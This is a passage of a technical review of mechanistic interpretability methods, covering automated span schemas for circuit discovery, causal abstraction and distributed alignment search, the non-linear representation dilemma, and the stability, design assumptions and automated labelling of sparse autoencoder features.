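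Haklay and colleagues checked whether each application of a schema was valid and how correct it was. An application is valid if it uses every span in the right order and assigns each token exactly once, which a program can test. Correctness is the extent to which a person applying the same schema would label the spans identically. The main results use the best of three runs for each combination of task, model and method. In those runs, between 92% and 100% of applications were valid, and correctness ranged from 82% to 100%. Of all 42 runs, 14 fell below the required 90% validity, including one at 48%. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B did not meet the thresholds at all.

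Neither check tests whether the schema is good. A person and Claude could agree perfectly on which words are the "Primary Subjects" even if that span hides the edge that matters. Haklay and colleagues judged the schemas by how faithful the resulting circuits were.

### Parity with human schemas

Haklay and colleagues used 500 sentences to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. They ran GPT-2 small on the indirect object and year tasks, and Llama-3-8B on the indirect object task and one based on Winobias, a test of gender bias. In a typical Winobias prompt, a doctor offers a nurse some apples "because she had too many of them", and the model must complete a statement about who "she" is. The right answer is "doctor", but Llama-3-8B answered "nurse" in about 65% of such cases, and the researchers kept only sentences where it made this kind of mistake.

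The main measure, hard faithfulness, is the share of test sentences on which the circuit alone predicts the same next token as the full model. All the schemas reached high faithfulness with much smaller circuits than the older method needed. Claude's schemas did better with the mask, and were then about as good as the human ones.

On the year task, the mask helped Claude divide the start year into its first two and last two digits, as the human schema did. Without the mask, Claude kept all four digits together. Even on this task, the ranking of the schemas depended on circuit size, with the unmasked schema giving less faithful circuits at small sizes but more faithful ones at large sizes. On Winobias, the human schema generally had the best results, although the curves are hard to compare. Small circuits often gave the right answer, "doctor", on sentences where the full model never does.

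Parity between the automated and human schemas is good evidence that automation can replace the manual work, which is what Haklay and colleagues set out to show, but weaker evidence about which units the model uses. The human schema for the year task gives each word its own span, except that it splits the start year, so matching it requires little insight. For the indirect object task, the human schema extends the roles that Wang and colleagues had published for GPT-2 small, and Claude may have learned about those roles in training. On Llama-3-8B, Claude's schemas did slightly better than the human one. Haklay and colleagues suggest that roles worked out for GPT-2 small may not suit the larger model.

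A circuit can be faithful even when the division behind it is wrong. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this with a dataset that mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct evidently handles the two tasks differently. Yet a single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits on their own tasks (0.92 and 0.60). A researcher could not tell from the mixed circuit's scores that it combined two mechanisms.

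Conversely, circuits with different edges may do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. So when two schemas lead to different circuits, the underlying computations may still be the same.

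The right division may also vary between models. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence of the indirect object task and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first, which supports Haklay and colleagues' decision to search the two orders separately. In Pythia-160M, however, the groups followed surface wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". A schema that fits one model could therefore average over real differences in another.

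### Comparing rival schemas

A better test of a division would compare it with other divisions at equal circuit size. Haklay and colleagues plot faithfulness against size for their human and automated schemas, but all of these make sense to a reader of English. The comparison also needs schemas that don't, such as one with the same number of spans but randomly placed boundaries. If random boundaries gave equally faithful circuits, the faithfulness of the sensible schema would be no evidence for its spans. If they gave less faithful circuits, that would support the sensible schema's boundaries, but not the names attached to its spans.

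Such a test must measure circuit size in token-level edges, because one edge between broad spans can stand for many of them. It must also keep only the edges that the search selected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues instead kept every outgoing edge of each selected node, apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. Each schema also needs several samples of sentences, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that resampling the data can change both the edges in a circuit and its faithfulness.

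Another check takes less compute because it uses scores that the method has already computed. For each edge and span, it divides the absolute value of the summed scores by the sum of their absolute values. In the example with Jason and Crystal, edge A gets 1/9, or 0.11, and edge B gets 3/3, or 1. A low ratio for an edge with large individual scores would show that the span is too broad for that edge. A span with a ratio of 1 may still not be a natural unit, because two unrelated words can have effects with the same sign.

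Researchers can also derive the division from the model's behaviour. Rai and colleagues did this for whole sentences, though not for the spans within them. They recorded which edges mattered for each sentence, grouped sentences with similar patterns, and searched for a circuit in each group. The method separated the task variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants, compared with two pairs under random grouping. For the many pairs with subtler differences, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

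These groups come from the network's own activity and have no names, so a person still has to work out what the sentences in each group have in common. Rai and colleagues leave open what to do with groups that are hard to describe clearly.

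## Choosing the variables of a causal model

A schema names parts of the input. Researchers can also name the steps of the computation through causal abstraction, which means writing a small algorithm that would solve the task and testing whether the network works the same way. The algorithm is a causal model, a set of named variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if each variable has a part of the network that plays its role. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) set out an early version that matched variables to groups of neurons.

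The variables are the explanatory vocabulary here, and a person writes them before the test begins.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers a, b and c, each between 1 and 10, without mistakes. The network could, for example, compute a + b and then add c, or compute b + c and then add a. Both methods always give the right total, so the network's answers can't show which of them it uses, if either.

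An interchange intervention can help to separate them. This is activation patching with a prediction attached. The researcher picks a base input and a source input, say 2 + 3 + 4 and 6 + 1 + 5. In the algorithm, the researcher runs the base but gives the intermediate variable its value from the source. In the network, the researcher does the same with the activations that are supposed to store that variable. If they do store it, the two answers should agree. Each candidate variable predicts a different answer:

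| Intermediate variable | Value in the source | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| b + c | 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| a + c | 11 | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| a + b + c | 12 | 12 |

Some pairs of inputs are less useful than this one because two variables predict the same answer. For a + b and b + c, this happens in about 7% of pairs.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

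IIA = (1/|D|) Σ_{(x, x′)∈D} 1[N(x, x′) = A(x, x′)]

D is a set of base and source pairs. N(x, x′) is the network's answer to the base x after a swap from the source x′, and A(x, x′) is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 if not.

Pîslar and colleagues looked for each variable in every layer. Up to layer 4 they could locate a, b and c individually, and by layer 11 they could locate only the total. In the layers between, no pair fitted perfectly, but a + b scored higher than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot use c when processing b. The total a + b + c had a perfect score in every layer, but this is uninformative because an algorithm with that variable has no intermediate step.

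Partial scores are hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm is mostly right when 70% of swaps succeed, or whether it could still be completely misleading. They assign different inputs to different algorithms and leave the remaining inputs unexplained. On a second task, a logic puzzle with 64 possible inputs, the best single algorithms fitted perfectly on about half of the inputs, and one combination fitted on 88%. The combined account is more accurate, but some of the gain comes from matching inputs to algorithms after seeing the scores. Combining algorithms also won't reveal a step the network takes if none of them includes it.

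Even a perfect score for a + b would not show that the network has added the two numbers, because the activations in question might hold 2 and 3 separately. Replacing them with 6 and 1 would then lead to the answer 11, just as replacing 5 with 7 would. To rule this out, the researcher has to look for a and b separately in those activations.

### Learning where a variable is stored

Because single neurons are often poor units, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions in activation space that hold a variable. With h as the base activations and h′ as the source activations, the swap is

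h_new = h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh)

The rows of the matrix R are the directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Rh is the base's position along them, and the formula replaces it with the source's position while leaving everything else unchanged.

For example, take two neurons whose activations add up to a + b and whose difference encodes something unrelated. The base input, where a + b is 5, gives (4, 1), and the source input, where it is 7, gives (2, 5). Copying either neuron's activation from source to base would change both the sum and the difference. Swapping only the component along the direction R = (1, 1)/√2 gives (5, 2), which has the source's sum of 7 and keeps the base's difference of 3.

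DAS finds R by gradient descent, adjusting it to bring the network's answers after many swaps closer to those the algorithm predicts. The network's own weights stay fixed. In the original method, the researcher also sets the number of directions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, had the search learn that number too.

DAS can locate a variable without anyone guessing where it is, but it trains on predictions from an algorithm that somebody wrote. If the network uses a different variable, DAS can't identify it, and may still find directions that fit the one it was given. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found such a case when they had a network judge lexical entailment, which is whether one word implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog". DAS found directions that perfectly matched a yes-or-no variable recording the answer, but when the researchers looked more closely,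 they could decompose these directions into representations of the individual words. They found no such decomposition in a second task, where the variable recorded whether two things were equal.

Researchers still use DAS, and the right algorithm is not always the obvious one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts such as months, though a researcher might expect it to count months with arithmetic that wraps around at twelve.

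DAS also leaves open which tokens to intervene on, and people usually choose them by a rule of thumb, such as taking the last token of a name. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice with a second network. The network receives a description in words, such as "the country of a city", and the activations of the model under study on two sentences, such as "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It selects a token in each sentence (here "nna", the end of "Vienna", and "Paris"), constructs the directions for "country", and copies the values along them from "Paris" to "nna". If this works, the model under study completes "Vienna is in" with "France".

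Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark with 23 attributes of entities such as cities and Nobel laureates. A method scores well if its swaps change the attribute they target and leave the others alone. On Llama-3-8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 out of 100 when trained separately for each type of entity, compared with 76.0 for an earlier version of DAS that used hand-picked tokens.

A search this flexible can find ways to score well without locating anything. HyperDAS could have learned to check whether the base sentence asks about the attribute in the description, then intervene somewhere effective if it does and nowhere if it doesn't. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the relevant part of the base sentence from it. In late layers, HyperDAS often intervened on punctuation in prompts formatted as code, where attributes weren't previously known to be stored. It may have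 discovered that attributes are stored there, or it may have found a convenient place to steer the answer.

HyperDAS can therefore find a concept where its users didn't expect it, but someone still has to specify the concept. RAVEL selects attributes that people already use, such as country and language. If Llama also sorts cities by a property with no English name, no description would lead HyperDAS to it.

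### Algorithms that fit any network

The alignment map is the function that translates activations into variables. In DAS it is a rotation, which only changes the directions along which a researcher measures the activations. The definition of causal abstraction permits far more complicated maps, and these can make an algorithm fit when it shouldn't.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) consider the task of deciding, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm computes one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair matches, then compares the two. A different circuit could compute the first variable but never the second, and work out the final answer directly from all four objects. In that circuit, the first variable and the final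 answer are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so a map that compares them can recover the missing variable. The circuit therefore passes as an implementation of the natural algorithm, though Geiger, Harding and Icard doubt whether it should.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. They make five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for strings of text.
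2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own, with at least one left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task fits the network perfectly if the map can be any reversible function and the swapped values come from real inputs. Since the activations identify the input, the map itself can compute the algorithm's variable from them and store it in one coordinate. After a swap, the remaining coordinates still identify the base input, so the map can look up the answer the algorithm requires and translate back to activations that produce it.

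The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the indirect object task. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. The algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size, with scores of up to 100%, when the map was a reversible neural network. These models were untrained and could not do the task, so they can't have been using the variable to do it. The experiment is more damaging than the theorem in this respect, because the theorem assumes a network that can do the task.

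Several algorithms can also fit the same trained network, as Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by studying networks small enough to search thoroughly. They found that different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, that one circuit had several valid interpretations, and that one algorithm could match different sets of directions in a network. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that fits, and these explanations were not identifiable. In the matching task, for example, if each object is just a 0 or a 1, comparing the first with the second and the third with the fourth always leads to the same final answer as comparing the first with the third and the second with the fourth. The intermediate variables have different meanings, but the answers alone are no reason to prefer either set. Interventions rule out some competing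 explanations of this kind, but Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found that more than one can remain.

An algorithm can have the right structure but the wrong names for its variables. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that existing definitions of interpretability are too vague to guide the design of interpretable models. A usable definition has to cover names as well as structure, because interventions test only the structure. Suppose a network for the matching task stores one yes-or-no value per pair, and a researcher labels matching pairs "different" and non-matching pairs "same". The final step only checks whether the two values agree, and reversing both names doesn't change that. Every intervention that swaps values therefore leads to the same prediction under either naming, and the score is identical, but anyone who used the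 reversed names to read the network's state would be wrong about every pair.

In this case, anyone who looked at the objects would see the mistake. It would be harder to notice if the variable were something like "certain" or "uncertain", which nobody can determine from the input.

### Restricting the map

The usual reply to Sutter, Minder and colleagues is that researchers don't use unlimited maps. DAS allows only rotations, and the theorem does not apply to those. The Pythia experiments support this reply. With a linear map, the score for the 410-million-parameter model rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. The restricted test can therefore distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. (It is not flawless, as the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.)

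Another check is to test a map on new inputs. In one experiment, Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the complicated map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. The score was low, which suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names. The main experiments did not reveal this problem because their test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences.

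However, linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a deliberately absurd rule that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Pythia-1B, a competent model of English, does not follow this rule. But its activations contain one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another that pushes the verb towards the plural. A linear map can combine the two into a single variable whose direction lies between them. Copying that variable's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man shifts the activations along both directions, and the verb becomes plural.

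The map that achieved this was a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear step on just two dimensions. Its effects were strong on held-out sentences, so a standard test on new inputs would not have exposed the illusion. Rotations alone had weaker effects, although Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that they can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, study the wider problem that interventions can put a network into states it would not normally enter.

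It is implausible that gender controls verb number. The risk is greater with a plausible variable, such as the "carry" in two-digit addition, which the second experiment tested. To add 27 and 64 by hand, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1. If Llama-3.1-8B does the same, replacing its carry with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. The experiment found no such variable using rotations, but it found one that worked well using the slightly more flexible map.

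Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had used. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model, and removing two random dimensions gave about the same result. This is good evidence, though not proof, that Llama doesn't need those dimensions to add, because backup parts could have taken over. They also moved activations around within the two dimensions and recorded the model's answers, which showed a difference between the carry and a real variable that an accuracy score alone would not show. For the real variable, whether the subject of an ordinary English sentence is singular or plural, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produced the matching verb form. For the carry, all the inputs lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the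 answer.

Restricting the map is still worthwhile, because the test is uninformative without a restriction. But the restriction assumes something about how networks store concepts, and researchers disagree about how well that assumption holds. Geiger, Harding and Icard list successful linear analyses of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar, among others. They acknowledge that small recurrent networks can store sequences non-linearly, using the size of an activation to encode a symbol's position, but they knew of no large pretrained language model that stores a causal variable this way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see strong evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues count as non-linear and Geiger, Harding and Icard count as a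 linear feature with more than one dimension.

The assumption of linearity determines what researchers can find. If a linear search for the carry fails, Llama may not use a carry, or it may store one in a form that a linear map cannot express. A more flexible map might distinguish these cases, but it would also be more likely to construct a carry that isn't there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues have no general solution, and advise using a linear map if there is reason to believe that the concept is stored linearly. DAS alone can't supply that reason because it assumes linearity.

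Researchers can measure how easily a given map fits when it shouldn't. They can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, and on the trained network with an irrelevant variable, such as gender to explain verb number. If either control scores as well as the proposed variable, the score is not evidence for that variable. If both score much worse, the score supports the proposed variable, but only over the alternatives that researchers thought to test.

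## Sparse autoencoder features and their labels

A causal model can contain only the variables someone thought to include. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main attempt to get the units of explanation from the network instead. An SAE's training loss depends only on how accurately and sparsely it reconstructs activations, and nobody gives it a list of concepts. Two choices still determine the vocabulary: which directions go into the dictionary and which words describe each one. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, separates these choices, offering 15 ways to build the dictionary and three ways to interpret its entries. The labels can be bad even when the directions are useful, and convincing even when the directions are arbitrary.

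### Same data, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether training an SAE twice gives the same dictionary, as it would if an SAE simply read off a network's features. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

The features in an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible on average. Each feature in these SAEs has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if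 matching by encoder and matching by decoder both gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that were trained on the same model and data but started from different random seeds. On Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42% of them. On Llama-3-8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Overlap was lower in SAEs with more features and increased with longer training.

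The unmatched features had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a similarity of 0.10, so a researcher who had trained only that SAE would probably have missed the feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a list of the features the network uses.

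In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

Stitching tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete by copying a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the feature has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. An SAE for GPT-2 small with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure". An SAE half that size had nothing similar, and its reconstructions were much worse on text where the "make sure" feature was active. Of the larger SAE's 1,536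 features, 657 had no close match in the smaller one.

Larger dictionaries also contain entries for combinations of features. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. A small SAE with an entry for each can rebuild a blue square with two coefficients of 1, and the sparsity penalty, which adds up the coefficients, is 2. A larger SAE can add an entry halfway between the two directions and rebuild the same activations equally well with a single coefficient of √2, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. Training therefore favours a "blue square" entry even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

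Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, with about four active at a time, and explained 55% of the variance in 49,152 feature directions. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the labels of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

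This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are composites. It is weaker evidence about the network, which may not build its representation of Einstein from these parts, and 45% of the variance remains unexplained. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits their task. Researchers therefore still decide how fine-grained the vocabulary is.

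### What recurs between runs

A feature that fails to reappear may be noise, or the second SAE may have described the same part of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to tell these cases apart by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They estimated the probability that feature i reappears in a new run as

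p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

where N is the number of other SAEs, here 95, and Xᵢ is how many of them contain a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to feature i. They called a feature stable if p̂ᵢ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of features and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable features did far less damage than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being active less often. Typical unstable features responded to spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones.

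The unstable features rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but the region of activation space they jointly spanned did. The main directions of that region in one SAE closely approximated the corresponding region in the others. Similarly, two people can describe every position on the same map without sharing a direction, if one uses distances north and east and the other uses distances north-east and south-east.

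Dictionary-learning theory explains why this can happen. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) cites a condition under which a vector has only one representation that uses k dictionary entries:

spark(A) > 2k

The spark of a dictionary A is the smallest number of its entries that are linearly dependent, meaning some combination of them cancels out. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so a dictionary with three or more entries in one plane has a spark of at most 3. The condition then fails if two entries can be active together.

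Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a learned feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

This result supports the idea that dictionaries reflect something in the network, even where they disagree. Part of the mismatch that Paulo and Belrose found may come from SAEs learning different directions within the same region. But if one run contains "north-east" and another contains "north", a label can describe either direction accurately without being the network's own term. Knowing the shared region narrows down the possible directions only modestly, since its effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues add that they haven't shown that every unstable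 feature arises in this way.

A feature with a weak average effect can still be important. The unstable features were active on about one token in 550, so a feature that mattered greatly in a rare situation would barely change the average. An SAE can also miss rare features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. Comparing runs won't reveal a feature that every run misses.

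### The shape of concept that a design assumes

Features can also recur because every run uses the same kind of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out what different SAE designs assume about how a network arranges its concepts. In the standard design, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, has the same limitation. TopK keeps the k strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. Competition between features lets TopK separate concepts by angle, but the design assumes that every concept needs the same number of features.

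Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters that stood in for concepts. For a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate, the best feature in a standard or JumpReLU SAE scored at most 0.5 on F1. (F1 combines the share of a feature's activations that fall in the cluster with the share of the cluster that activates the feature, and 1 is perfect.) Both designs scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate. A second dataset had clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variance in a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so a k that suited the cluster with the fewest dimensions was too small for the others.

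Gerasimov and colleagues compared the same three designs on GPT-2, with about 60 features active at a time:

| Design | Assumption about concepts | Stable features | Unstable features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | A flat boundary isolates each one | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| JumpReLU | A flat boundary isolates each one | 62% | 3% | 88% |
| TopK | They differ by angle and have equal dimension | 52% | 10% | 89% |

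The most stable sparse autoencoder design also leaves the most unexplained. Its stability shows that training reliably reaches a similar dictionary, but concepts that violate the design's assumption could be missing from the dictionary every time.

Hindupur and colleagues propose an alternative called SpaDE, whose features respond to an activation's distance from learned points, and the number that respond can vary. SpaDE isolated both kinds of cluster perfectly, and its best features also matched parts of speech in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar. But SpaDE itself assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into many. It found concepts that other designs missed, but the tests used known and mostly mutually exclusive categories, so they don't show how many concepts SpaDE would miss.

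Some concepts, such as the circle of weekdays, do not correspond to a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to represent such a shape. One uses a group of directions that span the space containing it. Many different groups span the same space, so separate training runs may produce different features that capture the same circle. The other uses a set of points that mark positions along the shape, so one feature might represent the area around Tuesday. A person reading the labels would get a different vocabulary in each case, even though the network was the same.

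### Labels from inputs and outputs

Once the dictionary is fixed, an explainer model usually writes a label for each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with two based on the feature's effect. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn activations into token scores, which shows the tokens the feature directly promotes. The other amplifies the feature while the model reads random text and records which token scores change most. An explainer model then turns either list of tokens into a label.

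Input-based and output-based labels for the same feature can differ a great deal. One feature was active on passages such as "a full out bidding war" and "only way Amazon wins this game", and its input-based label was about bidding and offers in a competitive context. The tokens it promoted were forms of "war" in several languages. Together, the two labels suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "culture war", which a reader would not have concluded from either label alone.

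Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels on both inputs and outputs. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For outputs, the researchers amplified the feature and, separately, two random features, and a judge model had to pick the text that matched the label. Input-based labels generally did better on the input test and output-based labels on the output test, often by up to 15–30%. Combining all three methods gave the best results. The output-based labels also helped find text that activated some "dead" features, which had never been active on the text researchers had tried.

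A vague label can pass the input test. The output methods show the explainer only single tokens, so a feature that changes the structure of an argument, for instance, might produce an uninformative list.

The prompt also affects label quality. *FADE* (2025) compares prompts that differ in how they mark activations and in how many passages and worked examples they include. More passages and a stronger explainer led to better labels. Features in larger dictionaries were harder to label because they are narrower, and a slightly wrong description that still activates a broad feature can miss a narrow one completely.

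Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much such choices change the scores. Their reliability measure is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the scores rank features consistently. When only the label's wording changed, reliability for detection scores was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on Apertus-8B, a larger model. It was 0.75 and 0.85 with a different explainer, and 0.18 and 0.07 with a new random draw of passages. The labels stayed similar in meaning throughout, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that, instead of writing a label in one pass, proposes several explanations for a feature and repeatedly tests and refines them.

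### High scores on untrained networks

A label can also be accurate when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, in which a scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the label.

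The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were more clearly separated in small models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that replaced every occurrence of a token with fresh random noise as input to the trained model, so "lock" had a different starting vector each time. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The control helps explain the result because even a random network processes each token consistently. An SAE can therefore find a direction that is active on "lock" and almost nothing else. The label "the word 'lock'" is then correct and scores highly, but the regularity comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

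Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, looking for a difference that the scores had missed. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as it should if features become more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. The noise control also had a wide spread, so a wide spread does not prove that a feature is abstract.

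A high score therefore shows that a label predicts when a feature is active. It doesn't show that training created the feature or that the model uses it, and an average score for a whole SAE is weak evidence of either. SAEs with parts held at or near random values also score well, averaging 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained ones in tests by Korznikov and colleagues. These results mean that label scores need a random baseline, as scores for causal models do. They don't make the features of trained models meaningless, and Heap and colleagues accept that some of those features clearly come from learned computation.

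Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 using detection scores instead of fuzzing, which was unreliable in van der Ben and colleagues' tests. Labels for the random network could still score highly. Feature stability did distinguish the trained network from the random one. Across a wide range of similarity thresholds, the trained model had many stable features, while the share of stable features in the random model collapsed.

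### Searching for concepts nobody specified

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that critics have tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. In the studies with negative results, the researchers already knew which concepts they were interested in. One study used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, and found that classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained on the original activations. Another used 500 concepts and found that prompting a model worked better than using an SAE, both for detecting a concept and for making the model write about it. Peng and colleagues consider these results unsurprising, since an SAE's reconstruction loses information and language models are trained to follow instructions.

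SAEs have done better when researchers were looking for concepts they had not specified in advance. In one study, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than rival methods, including prompting a language model directly, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

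A second study used a close relative of SAEs to examine how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and interventions supported this. When the model added 36 and 59, the active features included one for a final digit of 5 and one for adding numbers near 40 and 50. The headline study is better evidence for SAEs in particular, because it compared them with other methods on the same task.

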